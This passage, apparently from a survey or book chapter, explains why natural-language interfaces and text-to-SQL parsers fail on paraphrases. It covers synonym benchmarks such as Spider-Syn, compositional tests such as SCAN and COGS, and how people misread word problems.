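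This works well when the user already knows that a wording will fail, but it doesn't help anyone predict which wordings will, and the user first has to learn the exact form of the definitions. Even a correction could mislead a user who expected LIFER to remember it as a person would. In one session that Paris reproduces, a user asked about assistant professors in "compsci", LIFER rejected the word, and the user told it to use "CS" instead. The question then worked, but when the user typed "compsci" in the next question, LIFER rejected it again because the instruction had applied to only one question.

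LIFER also accepted fragments as follow-up questions. After a full question about the home port "of the Constellation", a user could type just "of the Nautilus?" and get the home port of the other ship. "For the Nautilus?" failed because the template contained "of". Paris remarks that the failure makes sense to someone who knows how the program fills in fragments, and is incomprehensible to anyone else. A newcomer may not think to reword the question and may instead try to explain what they meant, which the program probably can't understand either.

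### Wolfram|Alpha between 2012 and 2015

Wolfram|Alpha is a website that computes answers from stored data and formulas. In May 2012, a user of the discussion site Reddit listed four ways of asking it how long a walk of 500 kilometres takes. All four had failed. In each case, the system had picked out one part of the question and searched for that:

- "Time it takes to walk 500km" led to a search for "time it".
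- "Time to walk 500km" led to a search for "walk".
- "How long does it take to walk 500km" led to a search for "how long does it take".
- "Time taken to walk 500km at average human walking speed" led to a search for "average human walking speed".

Stephen Wolfram (2012), in *Stephen Wolfram Q&A*, replied that "Time it takes to go 500km at 2mph" and "500km at average human walking speed" both worked. He thought the main difficulty was knowledge, not language. The system had a value for average walking speed, but "Time to walk 500km" leaves the speed out, so interpreting it required knowing that walking has a typical speed and that this was the figure to use. Wolfram called the shortening "linguistic compression".

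His explanation fits the first three wordings, which fail at recalling a fact, but not the fourth, "Time taken to walk 500km at average human walking speed". That wording describes the speed in exactly the words that worked in Wolfram's own version, and it includes everything the calculation needs. Adding "time taken to walk" seems to have been enough to make it fail, which points to a gap in recognising the sentence or combining its words. Wolfram thought a planned upgrade might make the user's examples work.

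He was particularly pleased to have the whole series of attempts. Wolfram|Alpha recorded what people typed, but anonymised the records in a way that made it hard to tell which questions came from one person trying again. This was a problem for anyone following Watt's plan, since a user's second and third attempts show where the grammar has gaps.

Later that year, Wolfram|Alpha began to solve short arithmetic word problems. In an example from Peter Barendse's *Solving Word Problems with Wolfram|Alpha* (2012), the speaker has 12 apples, Jane has 7, and Jane gives the speaker 2. The system turned the question of how many more apples the speaker has than Jane into (12 + 2) − (7 − 2), which is 9. It could handle problems in which people gain, lose, swap or compare objects, but Barendse wrote that it couldn't cover every type of problem.

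In one of Barendse's examples, John has 3 cookies more than Bill, and Bill has half as many as John. The next day, a reader suggested adding problems about ages, such as one in which John is half Fred's age and Fred is ten years older than John. Apart from the numbers, the two problems lead to the same pair of equations, but a system that recognises stories by their wording may need a new rule for the second. Over the next two years, readers posted dozens more problems about trains, tanks and interest rates, and two readers asked why the site would not recognise theirs. In October 2014, Barendse wrote that the list had helped his team work on new types of problem.

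Wolfram|Alpha could also accept two wordings of a question and give a different answer to each. In *Different results for the same input specified using natural language*, a thread from about 2015 on Wolfram's community forum, a user compared two ways of asking how old the mathematician Ada Lovelace was when her father, Lord Byron, died. Subtracting her date of birth from his date of death gave 8 years, 4 months and 22 days. Asking for her "age" when he died gave 8 years, 4 months and 9 days. She was born on 10 December 1815 and he died on 19 April 1824, so the second answer is right.

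The user had opened the details of both answers and found the same two dates, so the difference must have arisen after the system retrieved them, when it calculated the interval or wrote it out. Nobody in the thread gave the cause. One person replied that both wordings now gave 9 days and denied that there had ever been a difference. Another had seen both answers and assumed that someone at Wolfram had fixed the problem.

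### Accepting more sentences or refusing more of them

Widening the grammar, as Watt proposed, reduces refusals but can lead to wrong answers. Some early systems went as far as matching a few words and ignoring the rest. Androutsopoulos and colleagues sketch a program that looks for "capital" followed by the name of a country. It answers "What is the capital of Italy?", "Print the capital of Italy" and "Could you please tell me what is the capital of Italy?" without any grammar. But when a user asked one real system of this kind for the "titles of employees in los angeles", it reported the state where each employee worked, because it read "in" as the postal abbreviation for Indiana.

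In *Towards a Theory of Natural Language Interfaces to Databases* (2003), Popescu, Etzioni and Kautz designed their system, PRECISE, to refuse a question rather than risk answering it wrongly. They argue that users would react to occasional wrong answers much as they would to a mouse that sometimes moved the pointer at random. A program that tells someone a restaurant is open on Sunday when it is closed loses that person's trust. PRECISE answers only questions they call *semantically tractable*. Every word in such a question, except small words such as "the", has to belong to exactly one item in the database, and the items have to fit together.

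Their example is "What are the HP jobs on a Unix system?", asked of a database of job advertisements. "System" names the column for computer platforms, and "Unix" can only be an entry in that column. "HP" could be a platform or a company, but "Unix" has to fill the platform column, so "HP" must be the company. PRECISE then searches for jobs where the company is HP and the platform is Unix. If it can't fit every word in, it asks the user for a paraphrase.

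Popescu and colleagues tested PRECISE on several hundred questions that university students had asked about restaurants, jobs and geography. Between 77.5% and 97% of the questions were tractable, depending on the database, and PRECISE answered all of those correctly. For the rest, it asks the user for a paraphrase, which leaves the user with Watt's original problem of guessing which wording will work. Popescu and colleagues do not claim that people will keep to the tractable questions.

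Wu tries to get the benefits of both remedies by having a language model help settle the question and fixed code produce the answer. The model can handle far more wordings than a hand-written grammar, so "Is a neuron here?" and "Is there a neuron here?" could both lead to the same question for the user to confirm. The fixed code works from a list of question types and produces no query for a request that fits none of them. Wu calls this *structural abstention*, in contrast to systems that produce an answer and then estimate whether to trust it. If the conversation isn't making progress, the system offers the closest questions it can answer, which is much more useful than just asking the user to try again because it shows them what the system can and can't answer.

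The design goes back to a system that ran between 2021 and 2024 and depends on people reading the confirmation. PLANES, a 1970s interface to naval aircraft records, asked users to approve its version of each question, and Paris warned that this could become tedious.

Confirmation might not have caught the Lovelace error either. Wu's design guarantees that the same confirmed question always leads to the same query. But if the list had one type for the interval between two dates and another for a person's age at an event, a user could correctly confirm either one, and the fixed code for each could return a different answer.

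## Synonyms for the names in a database

Someone who writes a grammar by hand can add "headcount" to the dictionary after a user tries it. A trained parser usually has no such dictionary, and it has to answer questions about databases outside its training examples, which may have unfamiliar table and column names. The people asking the questions often don't know those names either.

### From a question to a command

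Suppose a company keeps this table, named `branch`, in which `size` is the floor area in square metres:

| city | number_of_employees | size |
|---|---|---|
| Leeds | 40 | 850 |
| York | 25 | 1200 |

A typical trained parser from around 2020 reads the question together with the *schema*, the list of table and column names. Its neural network has an encoder, which converts each word and name into numbers that reflect the words around it, and a decoder, which uses these numbers to write a command in the database language SQL. The database then runs the command. To write the right command, the parser has to work out which table or column each noun phrase in the question refers to, which researchers call *schema linking*.

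Gan, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness of Text-to-SQL Models against Synonym Substitution*, explain that the leading systems did this by looking for words that the question and the schema had in common. Without this matching, their accuracy fell sharply. It works well for "What is the number of employees at the Leeds branch?", because the question contains the full name of the column. The system writes this command, and the database returns 40:

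```
SELECT number_of_employees FROM branch WHERE city = 'Leeds'
```

Someone else might ask, "What is the staff size of the Leeds branch?" The only word in "staff size" that matches a column is "size", so a system that relies on matching could write:

```
SELECT size FROM branch WHERE city = 'Leeds'
```

This returns 850, which is a floor area, although the command is valid SQL and differs from the first in only one name. A user who sees only "850" could easily mistake it for the number of staff. "Headcount" matches no column, so the system has to guess. If it read "count" as an instruction to count rows, it would answer 1, because Leeds has one row.

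The failure occurs at the first step, identifying the quantity. The trained parser gives an answer, whereas STUDENT, which compared phrases word by word, would have been unable to continue. PRECISE would have prompted the user for a paraphrase unless someone had listed "staff" as a synonym.

### Questions that repeat the column names

Researchers trained and tested many of these systems on Spider, a collection of questions paired with SQL commands. *SemanticAgent* (2026) lists 10,181 pairs, covering 200 databases from 138 subject areas. Systems are tested on databases that were not used in training, so a good score seemed to show that a system could handle unfamiliar names. By 2021, the best systems scored around 70%.

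The people who wrote Spider's questions knew SQL and could see the tables, as Chang, Wang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Dr.Spider*, so they tended to use the words they saw there. One question asks for the average, minimum and maximum age of all French singers, and the command takes the column `age` from the table `singer`. Only the link from "French" to the stored value "France" requires any knowledge.

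A system trained on questions that repeat the database's column names can learn to pick the column whose name appears in the question. This rule also works on the test databases, because their questions repeat the column names too. A system that only compares words can therefore score as well as one that has learned what "headcount" means.

### Removing the matching words

Gan and colleagues made Spider-Syn, a version of Spider without most of these matches. Four computer science graduates replaced words for tables and columns with common synonyms, so "population" became "number of people" or "number of residents". They changed 5,672 of 8,034 questions, usually in one place, and left every SQL command unchanged.

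The annotators chose synonyms to suit each database. "Flight code" can replace "flight number" in an aviation database, although "code" and "number" are not synonyms in general. They did not replace "nationality" with "country" where the database also recorded people's country of birth. The annotators checked one another's work, and native English speakers then reviewed it.

Some changes did not produce a strict paraphrase. In one question "dog" became "puppy", which works only because the database lists dogs and has no separate entry for puppies. But the annotators changed stored values like this in 27 cases, too few to account for the results below. Each system was trained on the original Spider, and the scores are the percentage of commands that matched the reference command.

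| System | Original questions | With synonyms |
|---|---|---|
| GNN | 48.5% | 23.6% |
| IRNet | 53.2% | 28.4% |
| RAT-SQL | 62.7% | 33.6% |
| RAT-SQL with BERT | 69.7% | 48.2% |

These figures understate the effect, because 161 of the 1,034 test questions were the same in both versions. On the questions that changed, the best system must have lost about 25 points.

Gan and colleagues also scored each part of that system's commands separately. The score for the part that specifies which columns to return fell from 0.91 to 0.70 out of 1, while the score for SQL's own keywords fell only from 0.90 to 0.88. The system still usually wrote the right kind of command, but it more often put the wrong names in it.

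Spider-Syn changed only the questions, so the new wordings may just have been harder to understand. Chang and colleagues tested this by changing the questions in some tests and only the databases in others. The table shows some of their results for PICARD, then the leading system on Spider. PICARD combined a large version of the language model T5 with a check that kept its SQL valid. Here a command counts as correct if it returns the right data.

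| Change | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Question uses a synonym for the column | 71.0% | 57.2% |
| Database column gets a synonym as its name | 73.0% | 56.5% |
| Database column gets an abbreviated name | 74.9% | 64.7% |
| Question implies the column ("which teachers" for "the name of teachers") | 86.9% | 64.9% |
| Question uses a synonym for a stored value | 72.5% | 53.0% |
| Database stores the same facts in another form | 88.7% | 43.7% |
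| Question reworded in none of the specific ways tested | 79.6% | 78.3% |

The starting scores differ because each test used its own selection of questions. Renaming a column lowered scores at least as much as rewording the question. PICARD correctly answered a question about the three youngest winners until the researchers renamed the column `winner_name` as `champ_name`. The question was no harder to read, so the lost match between its wording and the column name must have caused the error. The last row supports this conclusion, since ordinary rewording lowered PICARD's score only slightly when it left the clues to the columns, values and operations unchanged.

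The largest fall needs a separate explanation, because a list of synonyms would not be enough when a database stores a year of birth instead of an age. The system has to know how the two are related and change the calculation.

### Three remedies

One remedy is to train on synonyms. When Gan and colleagues trained RAT-SQL with BERT on the reworded questions, its score on Spider-Syn rose from 48.2% to 59.9%, while its score on the original questions fell from 69.7% to 67.8%. Some of the gain may have come from familiar words, because about a third of the substitutions in the test also appeared in training.

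Automatic substitution worked almost as well (58.5%) when a program chose each synonym based on the whole question. A cruder program that handled each word separately turned "Which courses are taught on days MTW?" into "Which trajectory are taught on jour MTW?" Training on questions like that cut the Spider-Syn score to 27.7%, far below the score with no remedy.

Training on paraphrases also left a gap in an earlier system, DBPal. Weir, Crotty and colleagues (2019) built it to generate its own training questions from templates and vary them with a large dictionary of paraphrases. On a set of questions about hospital patients, DBPal correctly answered 96% of the plainest wordings and 95% of those with a different sentence structure. It correctly answered 75% of the questions that used different words and 37% of those that left words out. Automatically varying the training questions added only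 about 1 point to DBPal's overall score on this set, but it added 17 points on a more complex database about geography.

The second remedy changes the system's input without changing the system itself. Gan and colleagues gave each column a list of alternative names. If one of them appeared in the question, a program replaced the column's usual name with it in the input. With "staff size" listed as an alternative for `number_of_employees`, the parser in the Leeds example would receive a table with a column called "staff size", and matching would work again. This needed no further training and raised the Spider-Syn score to 62.6%, the best result of any remedy.

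That figure is for an ideal case, because the list contained the synonyms used in the test. With a list that a program had compiled, the system scored 56.0%. The hand-made list did not help with words that were not on it. On questions that a program had altered to mislead the system, the score was 38.0% without the list and 34.2% with it. Anyone who maintains such a list has to guess what users will type next, just like someone writing a microgrammar.

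A system can also ask the user, as TQA did about "area". Weir and colleagues tested this with NaLIR, a rule-based system that could ask its users such questions. Even when the user always chose correctly, asking raised NaLIR's accuracy on the patient questions only from 15.6% to 21.4%. Its accuracy on the questions with different words stayed at 14%. NaLIR often found no column that might fit a reworded phrase, so it had no options to offer.

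The Leeds example shows another way for this remedy to fail. "Size" matches exactly one column, so a system that asks the user only when it finds two candidates would not ask. Wu's design, which has the user confirm every question, could catch the mistake, but only if the confirmation showed "floor area". A user who saw "size of the Leeds branch" might well approve it.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

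A language model is trained on far more text than any parser trained on Spider alone, and that text probably uses "headcount" and "number of employees" in similar sentences many times. Chang and colleagues had already found that larger models handled synonyms better. When questions used synonyms for column names, the smallest of three versions of T5 lost 37% of its score and the largest lost 26%.

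Researchers still use Spider-Syn to test newer systems, along with Spider-Realistic, which *SQL-of-Thought* (2025) describes as 508 Spider questions with the column names removed. *SQL-R1* (2025) reports that a model with 14 billion parameters scored 78.5% on Spider-Syn and 86.2% on Spider-Realistic, while a system built on GPT-4 scored 74.0% and 79.9%. These scores are the percentage of commands that returned the right data, so they are not comparable with the 48.2% from 2021, which is the percentage of commands that matched the expected command.

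A more serious problem with using these tests on recent models is that Spider-Syn and Spider-Realistic reuse Spider's commands, which have been public since 2018. A model that has memorised a command can produce the right column name without linking anything in the question to it. Memon, Jhaveri and colleagues (2026), in *LuthorSQL*, gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 the Spider-Realistic questions and the name of each database, but no table or column names. Its commands returned the right data for 94.7% of the questions, and 92.3% of them reproduced the reference command word for word. With access to the databases, it scored 92.7%.

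In *Evaluating NL2SQL via SQL2NL*, Safarzadeh, Oroojlooyjadid and Roth (2025) had language models write ten paraphrases of each of 1,000 Spider questions and compared them with the originals.

| Model | Original questions | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79.5% | 69.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 77.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 77.1% | 66.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.9% | 42.5% |

Missing synonyms are unlikely to explain much of this loss. The models wrote the paraphrases from the correct SQL command and the schema, which made them more likely to use the column names. The researchers also found proportionately fewer errors in tables and columns than with the original questions.

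Some of the loss probably comes from faulty paraphrases. One original question asks for each continent's id, name and number of countries. Its paraphrase, "What is the distribution of countries across different continents?", no longer asks for the id, so a sensible answer could be marked wrong. Safarzadeh and colleagues judged over 98% of their paraphrases reliable, but they relied mostly on an automatic similarity score that could miss an omission like this. When Chang and colleagues checked 500 paraphrases written by people, only 270 still asked for the same thing. Each model also answered its own paraphrases, so the smallest model's performance may have fallen most partly because it wrote the worst ones.

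The loss was much smaller on BIRD, a collection with larger databases. Llama 3.3 70B lost about 4 points on questions that combined two tables, and none on questions that needed one or three.

Rewording also helped with some questions. GPT-4o mini answered 81.3% of the questions correctly at least once when it tried each original wording ten times, and 84.6% when it tried ten paraphrases instead. A single paraphrase, however, did worse than a single attempt at the original. The paraphrases may have had an advantage, since their writer had seen the correct command. A user would still have to work out which of the ten answers was right.

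Memon and colleagues came closer to testing the names. They had another language model reword the questions and rename every table and column in eight BIRD databases, so that no new name shared a word of three or more letters with the old one. Opus 5.5 got 72.9% of 177 questions right, compared with 72.3% in the original version, a difference of one question. A loss as large as those in 2021 would have been obvious, but a test this small could miss a gap of a few points.

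The model had considerable help. It worked as an agent that could inspect the database and run up to eight queries before settling on an answer. In the Leeds example, it could learn from the column descriptions that `size` is a floor area. BIRD supplies an expert's hint with each question, which ordinary users would not provide. Opus 5.5 could also choose from candidate commands that a smaller model had proposed for the original databases and the researchers had translated into the new names. The result shows that renaming need not hurt an agent with this much help, but it does not show how the same model would do with only a question and a list of columns.

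Opus 5.5 scored even higher, 97.4%, on 227 new questions about databases published after its training ended. But a language model wrote both the questions and the SQL, and the questions often name the columns, as Spider's do.

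## Combining known words in new ways

A parser can misread a question because of a single word, such as "headcount". It can also know every word and still misread the question because its training data never combined those words in that way. The error then occurs when the system combines the words, the step that distinguishes "two boxes of twelve eggs" from "two boxes and twelve eggs".

*Compositional generalisation* is the ability to understand new combinations of known words and structures. Understanding a paraphrase often depends on it, because many paraphrases only rearrange familiar words. "Emma drew a balloon" and "A balloon was drawn by Emma" describe the same event, but a system that has encountered "draw" only in active sentences has to work out what the passive one means.

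### The argument from "John loves the girl"

Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn (1988), in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, pointed out that no English speaker understands "John loves the girl" without also understanding "the girl loves John", even though the two sentences aren't paraphrases. Fodor and Pylyshyn called this property of language ability *systematicity*. Someone who memorises a phrase book doesn't have it, and might learn how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

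Fodor and Pylyshyn's explanation is that sentences have parts. Suppose "John" and "the girl" are phrases of the same type, and a sentence can be formed by putting any phrase of that type on each side of "loves". That rule produces four sentences, including "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl", and anyone who has learned it can form all four. Fodor and Pylyshyn reasoned the same way about thoughts and concluded that the mind must build them from reusable parts.

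Hand-written grammars are systematic from the start. The toy grammar that rejected "Is there a neuron here?" lacked that sentence pattern, but it accepted "an astrocyte" wherever it accepted "a neuron".

Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against *connectionism*, the view that the mind is a network of simple units that learns by changing the strength of the connections between them. They accepted that someone could build a network that handled both sentences about John. But they objected that nothing in connectionist theory requires a network to do so, so the theory can't explain why people always can. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) makes the point with a language that has only four sentences. A system could store the four as a list and behave perfectly, but the list wouldn't explain why every speaker knows all four rather than just three.

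Connectionists replied that networks can represent parts too. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that Fodor and Pylyshyn had assumed otherwise, although several researchers had already tried to build networks with structured representations. One method, from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky, combines each word with its role in the sentence. Let "John" be the pair of numbers (1, 0) and "the girl" be (0, 1). Adding them gives (1, 1) whoever loves whom, so the sum loses the difference between the two sentences. Now let the role of lover be (1, 0) and the role of loved one be (0, 1), multiply each number for a word by each number for its role, and add up the resulting grids:

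| Sentence | First row (John) | Second row (the girl) |
|---|---|---|
| John loves the girl | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| The girl loves John | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

The two grids differ, even though they are built from the same words and roles. Fodor and Pylyshyn answered that any such design only implements a system of parts and rules in a network, which they had never said was impossible. Smolensky rejected their wider conclusion but, as Goodale and Mascarenhas note, agreed that networks need careful design to get the systematicity that rule-based systems have automatically.

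### How "jump twice" became a test

Neither side's argument could settle what an ordinary network would learn from examples. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, designed a test of this called SCAN. It has 13 words, which form 20,910 commands, and the task is to translate each command into a sequence of actions. These are some of the rules that define the correct translations:

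- translate(x twice) = translate(x) translate(x)
- translate(x and y) = translate(x) translate(y)
- translate(x after y) = translate(y) translate(x)

"Jump" translates as JUMP, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. "Jump left" translates as LTURN JUMP, a left turn and then a jump, so "jump left twice" becomes LTURN JUMP LTURN JUMP. The rule for "twice" is to repeat the translation of the phrase before it, whatever action that phrase describes.

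The networks received examples but no rules. In each system, one network read the command one word at a time and a second wrote out the actions. These were recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer used in today's language models. Lake and Baroni tried 180 versions and divided the commands into training and test sets in four ways.

| What the training set contained | What the test set contained | Best version overall | Best version on this test |
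|---|---|---|---|
| A random 80% of commands | The other 20% | 99.7% | 99.8% |
| All commands that need up to 22 actions | Commands that need 24 to 48 actions | 13.8% | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" by itself, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "turn left" | 90.0% | 90.3% |
| "Jump" by itself, and all commands without it | Longer commands with "jump" | 0.08% | 1.2% |

The random test is easier than it sounds. One test command, "jump opposite right after walk around right thrice", was new as a whole, but each half appeared 83 times in the training set. A network could translate it by joining the two familiar halves, without learning that "thrice" works with any verb. Such pieces were so common that the best version overall still scored about 93% after training on only 4% of the commands.

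In the "jump" test, the training set showed what "jump" meant but never used it in a longer command. It also showed "twice" with "walk", "run" and "look", so anyone who had worked out the rule for "twice" could have translated "jump twice" immediately. In a typical run, the network got only two of the longer "jump" commands right. Both began with a single jump followed by another action, as in "jump and run opposite right".

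To find the reason, Lake and Baroni compared the vectors, or lists of numbers, that the network used to represent each command. On a scale where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction, "run" scored 0.73 with "look" and 0.65 with "walk". The closest command to "jump" was "run", at only 0.15. The network had learned to treat the other verbs alike because they appeared in the same contexts, and "jump" had appeared in none of them.

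"Turn left" did not have this problem because its action, LTURN, also appears in the translations of "walk left", "run left" and many other commands. Even so, the network's errors suggest that it had not learned the rule. It correctly translated "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

The test with longer action sequences shows how this kind of learning can make a system treat two paraphrases differently. "Jump around left thrice" and "jump around left twice and jump around left" require the same 24 actions, but the first has four words and the second has eight. In training, the longest action sequences had always come with commands of eight or nine words, and the best version overall succeeded only on test commands of that length. It therefore failed on the four-word command but had some chance on the eight-word one.

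The "jump" test may be too demanding, because a person who reads "jump" already knows that it is a verb like "walk", and the network had no evidence of this. Lake and Baroni raised this point and added some longer "jump" commands to the training set. The network that had done best on the test then scored 38.3% on the remaining "jump" commands with 8 added, 77.8% with 16, and 88.4% with 32. Lack of evidence therefore explains part of the failure, but a system that had learned the rule for "twice" wouldn't have needed so many examples to extend it to one more verb.

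SCAN also has weaknesses as a measure. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the task, so that a system had to turn actions back into commands. They found that systems that did well on SCAN did not necessarily do well on the reversed task.

### Full sentences and database questions

COGS, a test from 2020, tests whether a system can work out the meaning of ordinary English sentences, which SCAN's commands barely resemble. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) gives the example "A hedgehog ate the cake". The correct output lists a hedgehog, a cake and an act of eating, and labels the hedgehog as the eater (the "agent") and the cake as the thing eaten (the "theme").

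COGS is closer to paraphrase because some of its tests move a known word into a different sentence pattern. *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025) gives the change from passive to active as an example. Another is the switch between patterns like "Emma gave a cake to Liam" and "Emma gave Liam a cake", which often caused failures, according to *CompoST* (2025). A system that learns a verb in one pattern but can't interpret it in the other will understand one wording of a question and fail on its paraphrase.

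Transformers scored 96% to 99% on COGS sentences like those in training but 16% to 35% on new combinations, according to *Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026). Three years after those results, an ordinary transformer did better, getting about 94% right on the 18 of the 21 test types that put familiar or newly learned words into known sentence structures.

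CFQ, from about the same time, applies the idea to questions that a system must turn into database queries. Its designers divided the data so that the training and test sets contain the same individual elements in similar proportions, but combine them as differently as possible. For example, the training set might include questions about who directed a film and who married an editor, while the test set includes a question about who married a film's director. *CompoST* reports that transformers did well on CFQ when the combinations resembled those in training, and that accuracy fell sharply when they didn't. Because CFQ controls the vocabulary, unfamiliar words can't explain the fall. A trained parser could have the same trouble with a planner's question even if it had a perfect list of synonyms.

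### Training a network to learn new words

Lake and Baroni suggested in their first paper that a network might learn rules better if it practised on many small languages with similar rules. Six years later, they tried this in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network* (2023), training a small transformer on 100,000 *episodes*, each with its own miniature language. This is *meta-learning*, or learning how to learn.

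In each episode, four made-up words stood for coloured circles and three others were instructions. In one example, "dax" means a red circle, "wif" a green circle and "lug" a blue circle. "Fep" repeats the word before it three times, so "dax fep" means RED RED RED. "Kiki" swaps what comes before it with what comes after, so "dax kiki lug" means BLUE RED.

In each episode, the network received up to 14 worked examples and a new instruction to translate, all as one input. Training adjusted its connections to make the right answer more likely. Word meanings changed between episodes, so "dax" might mean "red" in one and "repeat" in another. Memorising the meanings therefore didn't help, and the network had to work them out from the examples each time. During testing, its connections stayed fixed.

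The researchers gave 25 people the same sort of task. Participants saw 14 examples and then translated 10 new instructions, some of which used a word they had seen only by itself, like "jump" in SCAN. They gave the answer the rules require in 80.7% of cases. One early reply to Fodor and Pylyshyn was that human thought is less rule-like than they supposed, and the participants' mistakes partly support this. In about a quarter of the mistakes, people gave exactly one circle per word, as if "fep" were another colour.

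The network was right 82.4% of the time when it sampled answers according to the probabilities it gave them. When it always chose its most likely answer, the best of ten training runs got every instruction right. Its errors resembled people's, but this is weak evidence of similar thinking, because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-like errors into its training at about the rate people made them.

They also applied the method to SCAN and COGS, using training episodes in which words swapped meanings. The table compares the result with that of the same transformer trained in the usual way.

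| Test | Usual training | Meta-learning |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN: "jump" in longer commands | 0.7% | 99.8% |
| SCAN: "around right", never combined in training | 48.9% | 99.96% |
| SCAN: "opposite right", never combined in training | 0% | 99.9% |
| COGS: words in new combinations | 93.9% | 99.1% |

The gains are huge, but someone has to know which words are of the same type before exchanging them, and the original network lacked that information about "jump". The method also failed on every item in SCAN's test of longer action sequences and in COGS's three tests of new sentence structures.

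### Did the training supply the skill?

Critics objected that Lake and Baroni had trained the network on what they tested. The test languages were new, but the same procedure had generated both them and the training languages. Woydt, Wüst and colleagues (2025), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy*, ignored the arbitrary choice of words and colours and compared only the instructions. They found that 179 of the 200 languages held back to check the training used a combination of instructions that had already appeared in training. The network could have learned those combinations and then used the examples only to find out what each word meant.

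Goodale and Mascarenhas tested the limits of the version of the network that Lake and Baroni had described as perfectly systematic. Its training had included instructions that produced between two and eight circles. It could learn a word for "repeat three times", but not one for "repeat nine times" or even one that left its input unchanged. When Goodale and Mascarenhas trained a new network without any instruction that repeated something four times, it couldn't reliably learn a word for that either, although its training had included repeating things three and five times.

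The network also failed on instructions well within the range of its training. The original test included an instruction of the form "B surround B after B thrice", which the network translated correctly. The right answer is six circles of the same colour, so a network could pass even if it couldn't order them correctly. With "A surround B after B thrice", where order matters, the network gave the intended answer in only 46% of cases, or 70% if a second possible reading also counts. Showing it the examples in random order raised the 70% to 86%.

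Changing only the colours also affected the network's accuracy, even though the rule for "thrice" is the same for every colour. On that instruction, with the examples in their original order, the network was right in 62% of cases when green was the colour it had seen only by itself, and in 16% when that colour was yellow.

Lake and Baroni had already conceded much of this. They wrote that the method works when a new episode resembles the training episodes, and that it doesn't automatically extend to kinds of generalisation the network hasn't practised. They also suggested that children may become systematic through practice, so a skill that comes from training could still be genuine. The critics didn't test their new instructions on people, though they strongly suspect that people could follow them.

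An ordinary network can learn to use a new word in combinations it has practised with other words, which the networks of 2017 could not do. But on the evidence so far, the objection to the larger claim is right. A system whose success depends on the colour yellow hasn't met Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge, which was to explain why understanding one sentence guarantees understanding its variants.

### A general rule or similar examples

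Like the meta-trained network, large language models can learn a task from examples in their input while their connections stay fixed, and their training has been far more varied. Lake and Baroni tested GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on their made-up languages. Goodale and Mascarenhas report that it scored 58% and take this as a sign that broad training isn't enough. Lake and Baroni called the experiments preliminary, and a result from 2023 can't show what the much stronger models of 2026 would do.

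A high score on SCAN or COGS today would also be hard to interpret, because both tests have been public for years and models may have seen them in training. Claude Opus 5.5 could write most of Spider's database commands without seeing the tables, and other tests show signs of earlier exposure too. *LingGym* (2025) gave language models multiple-choice puzzles based on published grammars of various languages, with all the explanations removed. Every model still scored above the 25% expected from guessing, and larger models scored higher. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) reports that leading commercial models filled in hidden answer options from MMLU, a widely used exam for language models, far more often than expected by chance.

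A better test would be the pattern of successes and failures. If a system has a general rule for "twice", one example of a new verb should be enough, and accuracy shouldn't depend on which made-up word stands for which action. If it relies on similar examples, accuracy should rise gradually as examples are added, as it did with "jump", and fall as questions become less like anything in training. People made errors in nearly a fifth of their answers, so some errors are compatible with a rule. Errors that depend on something the rule ignores, such as the colour of a circle, are evidence against one.

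To run this test on a language model, researchers could invent words and grammars after its training has ended, define them in the prompt, and vary only those irrelevant details. They could learn more from a model with public training data, because they could search the data for the examples most similar to each test question and check whether accuracy depends on how similar those examples are.

The survey *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) distinguishes systematic behaviour from systematic representation. Tests of a network's answers measure only its behaviour, so even a perfect score would leave part of Fodor and Pylyshyn's question open. To find out whether a network uses the same internal parts for "jump twice" and "walk twice", researchers have to examine the network itself.

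## Word problems in which the wording suggests the wrong operation

A reader can know every word in a problem, combine the words correctly and still choose the wrong operation. Both people and machines do this. In 1983, Hudson asked children either how many more birds there were than worms or how many birds would not get a worm. With five birds, four worms and one worm per bird, the answer to both questions is 1. The second wording also suggests a way to find the answer, by handing out the worms and counting the birds left over. A child may not know what to do with "how many more" because it suggests no method.

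Opedal, Stolfo and colleagues (2024) cite Hudson's work in *Do Language Models Exhibit the Same Cognitive Biases in Problem Solving* as one of several studies in which rewording a problem drastically affected people's success, although the mathematical relationships stayed the same.

### Six students for every professor

Adults make mistakes of this kind in algebra. Ehrlich, Soloway and Abbott (1982), in *Styles Of Thinking*, discuss a problem that Clement and his colleagues had given to engineering students. The students had to write an equation for "There are six times as many students as professors at this university", using S for the number of students and P for the number of professors. 63% of them got it right. The most common wrong answer had the 6 on the wrong side:

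- Correct equation: S = 6P
- Reversed equation: 6S = P

With 10 professors and 60 students, the correct equation becomes 60 = 60 and the reversed one becomes 360 = 10.

Interviews with some of the students revealed two ways of arriving at the reversed equation. Some students had copied the word order, so that "six", "students" and "professors" became 6, S and P. Others knew which group was larger. One of them pointed to 6S and explained that there were six students to one professor, using S as a label for students when it should have stood for the number of students. The equation alone does not show which mistake a student made.

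Students found it much harder to write an equation for a similar problem, in which five people at Mindy's restaurant order strudel for every four who order cheesecake. Only 27% of the class wrote a correct equation, such as 5C = 4S, and the typical error was again a reversal, 4C = 5S.

Ehrlich and colleagues then asked for the answer to the restaurant problem in different ways. One version asked for an equation to represent the statement, another for a mathematical function to calculate the number of cheesecakes from the number of strudels, and a third for a computer program to do the same. Each student saw only one version. The percentages here come from the researchers' counts of right and wrong answers.

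| What the student had to write | Correct, non-programmers | Correct, programmers |
|---|---|---|
| An equation | 60% | 43% |
| A function | 67% | 69% |
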